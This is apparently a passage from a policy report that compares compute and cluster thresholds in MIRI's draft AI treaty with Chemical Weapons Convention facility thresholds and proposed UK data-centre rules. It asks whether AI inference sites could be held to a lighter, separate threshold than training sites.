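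The 100 MW site would become a covered cluster as soon as its first rack arrived, since a rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 11 times the permitted capacity. But the treaty would give little warning during construction, because the site would not yet contain any chips. The main advance notice would come from a requirement to report any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. MIRI can accept such a short period because the coalition would also track every new chip from the factory. A national authority without such tracking would need a separate notice, based on planned power or chip orders, to learn about the site earlier.

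### What 16 chips could do

MIRI chose the cluster limit to make a banned training run impractically slow on unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, they would need five years (1.58 × 10^8 seconds) to reach 10^24 operations.

MIRI's own figure of two years assumes that the chips run at 50 percent of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on them. The two-year figure is more relevant legally, because the draft counts operations in whatever format the developer used if that gives the higher total. Even two years would be extremely long for a training run. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, which used over three times as many operations, in 54 days.

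| Limit in the draft | 16-bit, 40 percent of peak | 8-bit, 50 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations: approval required | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 operations: ban on post-training older models | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 operations: ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit does much less to enforce the post-training ban. Under MIRI's assumptions, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could download an existing model and post-train it for 73 days before reaching the banned amount of compute. The run would then be illegal, but nobody checking the register would have a reason to look for it. Since RL now accounts for a larger part of model development than it did for V3, this gap may matter more than one would expect from the five-year figure.

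### The dispute over 16 H100s

One reader of the proposal objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 operations without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match them. The reader was willing to accept a limit that would make this take 50 years. After allowing for methods to become ten times more efficient, the reader arrived at about 64 H100s.

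MIRI replied that the two sides were protecting different limits. The treaty bans training at 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth of the reader's figure. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s could reach that limit in six months.

The reply is correct as arithmetic, since the size of an unregistered cluster has to follow from the size of the run that the treaty forbids, but the choice of 10^24 is still open to dispute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It also says that today's most advanced models, which used far more than 10^24, are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI set the limit lower because a mistake could be irreversible, and because it expected developers to get more out of each operation during the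 one or two years before a treaty took effect. Someone who is less worried about extinction, or who wants stronger evidence before banning anything, could reasonably choose a higher limit for training and therefore for clusters.

But the reader allowed too little for better methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two years, not 50.

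The same trend could make MIRI's limit too high. If methods improved threefold a year, about five H100s could do the work of 16 after one year, and two could do it after two years. MIRI says the limit might have to drop to eight, and the treaty would restrict research into better training methods partly to keep it from dropping further. Barnett thinks controls based on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A country that adopted the 16-chip limit as a notification threshold without restricting research would lack the treaty's means of slowing these improvements.

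### How many sites a lower threshold adds

There is no good public count of AI clusters by size. The closest substitute is Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate of the world's data centers by power capacity, which gives ranges they considered 70 percent likely to be right. It includes data centers for banking, video, email and every other use, and only a small fraction of the large ones contained big AI clusters. The figures therefore show how many places an authority might have to check, rather than how many would have to report. They also predate much of the recent construction for AI.

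| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centers at or above that power, 2023 | Time to reach 10^24 operations (16-bit, 40 percent of peak) | MIRI's target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 110 to 225 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No separate estimate | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months | Day 100 |
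| 16 | 0.02 MW | No estimate | 5 years | Year 2 |

Lowering a threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would multiply the number of candidate sites by between 8 and 90. The range is wide because the number of sites at each threshold is uncertain. MIRI's limit is lower still, and Pilz and Heim give no figure for that level.

Most of the additional owners would be small, because most AI chips are in a few large data centers. But together they could still have to file many notices. If 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were in clusters of 50, there would be about 4,000 such clusters, which might belong to university departments, start-ups or hospitals. MIRI points out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely be affected.

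Small clusters are also much harder to find if their owners don't report them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how each detection method weakens as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

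The cited satellite test detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was a single study with few small sites, so 10 MW is only a rough boundary. Smaller data centers are also harder to identify from electricity records. A steady load of 10 MW could come from a data center, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, while one of 100 kW could come from any of millions of ordinary businesses.

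Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as a threshold falls. MIRI largely agrees about its own threshold, writing that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft's timetables reflect this difficulty. Article V allows 120 days to register every covered cluster, but under a more detailed plan in an appendix, registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100s is expected to take until the second year.

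A national regulator would have advantages such as sales records, local inspectors and the power to fine owners, but a threshold far below 10 MW would still depend heavily on owners' honesty.

The treaty would also require small owners to do much more than give notice. Clusters below 1,000 H100s would generally have to move into larger monitored facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this very burdensome, because many companies already rent computing in the same way, and it suggests compensation or cheap electricity to encourage cooperation. But a hospital that ran one existing model on three servers would still have to give up physical control of them.

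### Whether a more modest treaty needs so low a limit

Other proposals that allow larger training runs also allow larger unregulated clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two such proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre. Both ban training only above 10^27 operations. The Miotti proposal begins regulating clusters at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and the Aguirre proposal at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s.

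The same reasoning can produce a threshold for a government that only wants to know where a run of 10^26 operations could take place. To cover every site that could finish such a run alone within a year, the threshold would have to be about 8,000 H100s, assuming they run at 40 percent of peak. A site that size would draw roughly 8 MW, close to the point at which satellites become useful, and by the 2023 estimates there would be at most a few thousand candidate sites worldwide. Training spread across smaller sites could still escape the threshold, but a government that only wants early warning might accept that.

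Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. He makes an exception for governments willing to accept considerably less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work. A notification rule is closer to that exception. MIRI's plan for reaching the treaty in stages also starts with less monitoring. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures that included the locations and capacities of data centers used for high-consequence AI systems, and would notify each other of major training runs. MIRI does not suggest a 16-chip limit for these disclosures. Before the treaty took effect, MIRI would have national authorities track clusters above 1,000 H100s and concentrate on those above 10,000.

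A higher threshold helps the case for separating training from inference because a government with modest aims can tolerate some mistakes, so it loses less if an exempt inference site turns out to be training. But it also weakens the case, because a threshold of 8,000 H100s already excludes the small owners who would benefit most from an exemption. The remaining owners have chips worth about $250 million at MIRI's price, so a notice is a minor expense for them. They are also more likely to be able to switch between uses, as SpaceX and Anthropic did at Colossus 1. Confidentiality is still a reason for lighter treatment, but the authority could address this by asking inference sites for less detail.

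The argument changes if developers create a model that is dangerous to run. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models have about 1 TB of parameters, which would fit in the memory of a cluster just below MIRI's limit. The draft treaty accepts this because MIRI does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. If one were, Barnett says, states would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. A government that still wanted two thresholds would then need to set the inference threshold far below the training threshold.

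## Different thresholds for different uses in chemical weapons and UK data center law

MIRI's draft would apply one limit to every cluster, but two legal regimes set different thresholds for facilities that look similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has two thresholds for factories that make ordinary chemicals, and a British cybersecurity bill would create two for data centers. In both cases, an outsider can check which threshold applies once the site is running.

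### Chemical sites: 200 tonnes or 30

The Convention lists the chemicals that cause most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk. A factory that makes none of the listed chemicals may still have equipment that could make them. Part IX of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore covers "other chemical production facilities", which make discrete organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. A discrete organic chemical is, roughly, any single identifiable carbon compound, including solvents, drug ingredients and pesticides.

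Each member state has to list a site if either of these statements was true in the previous calendar year:

- The site made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in total.
- At least one plant on the site made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (a "PSF chemical").

A site that made only hydrocarbons or explosives stays off the list, whatever the volume.

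Part IX does not give reasons for these distinctions, but the chemistry explains most of them. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A company that makes a phosphorus pesticide already has some of the equipment and skills needed to make a nerve agent. Hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen, and they come mostly from enormous refineries and petrochemical works that are hard to convert to other products. The exemption for explosives is harder to justify on chemical grounds and may owe something to military secrecy.

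Inspections have their own threshold. A PSF plant is open to routine inspection only if it made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical or its site qualifies by total production. NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention, states that across the treaty as a whole, many factories that file declarations are too small to inspect.

| What a site made last year | On the list? | Open to routine inspection? |
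|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes of acetone | No | No |
| 250 tonnes of drug ingredients without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Yes | Yes |
| 50 tonnes of one phosphorus pesticide | Yes | No |
| 250 tonnes of one phosphorus pesticide | Yes | Yes |
| 25 tonnes each of six PSF chemicals | No | No |
| 500,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons and nothing else | No | No |

Under the low threshold, small PSF plants must therefore be listed, but they don't add to the inspectors' workload. The operator has to provide only the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production within broad ranges. A site making 1,100 tonnes of ordinary chemicals reports the same range as one making 9,000, which protects some commercial information.

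Officials can check all of this without deciding what the owner was planning. A factory that made a phosphorus compound bought phosphorus, sold or stored the product, and probably left traces in its pipes and waste. Officials also don't have to judge proportions, because the hydrocarbon exemption covers only plants that "exclusively produced" hydrocarbons. A refinery that made some other organic chemical last year can no longer claim it.

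### Plants that can switch products

The site with six PSF chemicals in the table is a problem for this scheme. On a plain reading of Part IX, it goes unlisted because each chemical is below 30 tonnes and the total is below 200. Yet a plant that makes small batches of many products is more worrying than one that makes a single product all year, because it is designed to switch products. Workers can clean the reactors, connect different pipes and start on another chemical, often within days or weeks. Switching to a nerve agent would usually take longer, because the workers would need protection from it.

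The tonnage thresholds measure the previous year's output, which is a poor indicator of how easily a plant could make something else. A company could use corrosion-resistant reactors to make 100 tonnes of perfume ingredients without ever appearing on the list.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has argued about such multipurpose plants since the 2000s. Rogelio Pfirter, its Director-General from 2002 to 2010, wanted more inspections at other chemical production facilities, aimed at the flexible ones. Many developing countries objected, arguing that the schedules rank chemicals by risk, so inspectors should concentrate on factories that handle scheduled chemicals rather than unlisted ones. Some of these countries also had large and growing chemical industries, which would have received many of the extra inspections.

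Both positions have some basis in the text. The schedules reflect a judgment about which chemicals are most dangerous. But Part IX also requires the OPCW's staff to choose sites by weighted random selection, based partly on what they know about "the characteristics of the plant site and the activities carried out there". The other factors are a fair geographical spread and proposals from member states. Members could not agree on how to count their own proposals, so in 2007 the staff announced a revised weighting based on details already in the declarations, and began using it in 2008. One such detail is the type of product, for which the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) lists codes.

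Weighting matters because inspections are scarce. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year. Roughly 170 of those were at other chemical production facilities, which numbered more than 4,000. At that rate, the average site would have an inspection about once every 25 years.

The treaty also caps annual visits to each country's Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities at a combined total of three plus 5 percent of the sites declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive up to five visits a year, one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, one for every 50.

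Suppose 100 of those 1,000 sites are easily convertible. If inspectors chose at random with equal weights, they would visit about two of the 100 each year. If each convertible site had five times the weight of any other, they would visit about seven, and the average interval between visits would fall from 50 years to 14. These numbers are invented, since the treaty sets no weights. Weighting would make inspections of convertible sites considerably more likely without a new threshold, but only for sites on the list.

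Visits are also short, lasting no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them. Inspectors aim in particular to confirm that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but they see the company's records only if the inspected state agrees. They must give at least 120 hours' notice, and five days is long enough to stop a process and clean up, though perhaps not to remove every trace of it.

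### Last year's production and next year's

States update their lists within 90 days of the start of each year. A plant that began production in early January 2026 would therefore not have to appear until the end of March 2027, almost 15 months later. A plant under construction would not appear, however large it was.

The Convention sets stricter requirements for more dangerous chemicals. Under the rule in NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, a state must declare a site if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the past year or is expected to do so in the next. Part VIII of the verification annex requires the state to declare expected production 60 days before the year begins. If a company later decides to produce more, the state must declare the additional production at least five days before it starts.

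This is fairly close to a duty to report planned training. It works because a factory has to order raw materials and find buyers for a named chemical well in advance, and because officials can compare the forecast with the next declaration of past production. But the forecast covers next year's output at a plant that will be running by then. A company that has bought land for a data center and signed a power contract would have to forecast use several years ahead, without a production record.

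### UK data centers: 1 megawatt or 10

The British threshold depends on whom a data center serves. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would make data centers an essential service under regulations from 2018. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, a data center would be in scope if its rated IT load, the power supplied to its computing equipment in normal operation, is at least 1 MW. The threshold is 10 MW for an enterprise data center, which operates solely for its owner's IT needs.

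The bill was still not law at the end of November 2026. UK Parliament's official record of its stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that it was introduced on November 12, 2025, and had its third reading in the House of Commons on June 16, 2026. The House of Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered those amendments on November 24 and that the Lords were due to debate the Commons' changes on December 7. Even after the bill becomes law, the government will need secondary legislation to bring the data center rules into force.

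At the 140 kW per rack that Microsoft gives for Fairwater, eight racks would exceed 1 MW and 72 would exceed 10 MW. A large AI site would be in scope under either threshold, so the difference matters mainly to universities, banks, hospitals and smaller hosting companies. *Regulating data centres*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that small server rooms and buildings not designed as data centers would not be covered.

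The factsheet does not explain why the threshold for enterprise sites is ten times as high. In committee, the minister Kanishka Narayan defended the use of capacity in general, calling it "a proxy for their essential independent nature", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). His argument supports having a threshold but does not explain why there are two. The most likely reason is that a failure at a shared site hurts many organizations at once, while a failure at an enterprise site mainly hurts its owner, who already has a strong incentive to prevent it.

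The government's example shows the limits of that reasoning. In July 2022, two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave, and most clinical systems went down at three hospitals. If the trust owned those data centers and used them only for itself, they would almost certainly have been too small for the 10 MW threshold. Their failure still harmed thousands of patients. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that the 2018 regulations already apply to health services, which narrows the gap. Narayan also told the committee that a data center below the threshold could be partly covered if it was a critical supplier to an essential service.

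### What happens when a site changes category

Suppose a bank runs a 5 MW data center solely for its own use. The bank has nothing to report because the site is below the 10 MW threshold. If the bank then rents one hall to another company, the site no longer operates solely for its owner, so the 1 MW threshold applies and the bank becomes the operator of an essential service. Under the factsheet, operators have three months from designation to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. They must also report significant changes to information they have already provided, but the bank had provided none. Ofcom would therefore learn of the site weeks or months after the tenant moved in.

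This three-month delay is tolerable for cybersecurity because the bill is meant to keep services running, and its urgent deadlines are for incidents, which operators must first report within 24 hours. But the delay is long for AI training. If the hypothetical unreported 150 MW inference site described earlier switched to training, it could complete more than four runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming 150,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak.

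Whether a site serves only its owner is usually easier to establish than what its chips compute, because tenants sign contracts, pay rent and bring in their own equipment. But the test is less clear for cloud and AI companies. BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*, another law firm's account, describes the higher threshold as covering services provided "on an enterprise basis". A cloud company that rents out computing is clearly serving others, but an AI developer that runs a chatbot in its own building might argue that the computing is for its own IT needs, even if millions of other people use the chatbot. Mondaq reports that Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centers that only support other regulated digital services, to avoid two sets of duties for the same operation.

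The British distinction would also divide sites differently from one between training and inference, and would sometimes treat inference more strictly. A hosting company whose tenants ran finished models on 2 MW would have to give notice, but a developer that trained models on its own 5 MW site would not. The lease of Colossus 1 would have moved that site from the more lenient category to the stricter one at about the time its use changed from training to inference.

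This is not a flaw in a security law. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, treats AI data centers as a separate type, alongside enterprise, shared and very large cloud sites, but the bill's thresholds have no such category. The bill's provisions on AI instead include a clause, described in Miller's *Cyber security*, that would let the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The government could learn of an accident this way, but not which sites were training models.

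### How the two regimes compare with an AI split

| | Other chemical production facilities | UK data centers | Higher threshold for AI inference sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the threshold | What the site made last year | Whether it serves only its owner | What its chips will compute |
| Available evidence | Production records, stocks, samples | Ownership and contracts | Before opening, plans and the owner's word; later, network checks and monitoring |
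| When the authority learns | Up to 90 days after the year ends | Up to three months after designation | Before opening, if the notice is to give early warning |
| Time a site needs to convert | Often days or weeks between products, longer for a weapon | As long as it takes to bring in a tenant | Minutes to days if already equipped for training, months if not |
| Who reports a change | The state, in its yearly update | The operator | Owner or tenant, depending on the rule |

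The chemical rule is the better model for a site already in use. An authority could ask the operator of each large AI site what share of its chip-hours went to training in the past year, and accept an answer in broad ranges, as the OPCW does for tonnes of chemicals. Records of past jobs would support the answer, although logs are easier to delete than chemical traces are to remove from a reactor. The authority could then reduce reporting requirements for sites with a history of inference. It would still have to treat a new building as a possible training site, because it would have no history.

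The exclusivity tests in both regimes would be simple to copy but would help few AI companies. A site that "exclusively" ran finished models would be exempt until its first training job, so nobody would have to measure how a mixed site split its computing between training and inference. Even one night of fine-tuning would end the exemption, so the big cloud companies would probably not claim it.

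Convertible chemical plants are the closest parallel to general-purpose AI sites. When choosing which of these plants to inspect, the OPCW's staff gave more weight to what they knew about each listed site. An AI authority could do the same with network speed, memory and the owner's record of training. This would send inspectors to the most likely training sites even if every owner declared inference. The higher threshold would work better for deciding whom to inspect than for deciding who must give notice, because the authority would need the sites on file first.
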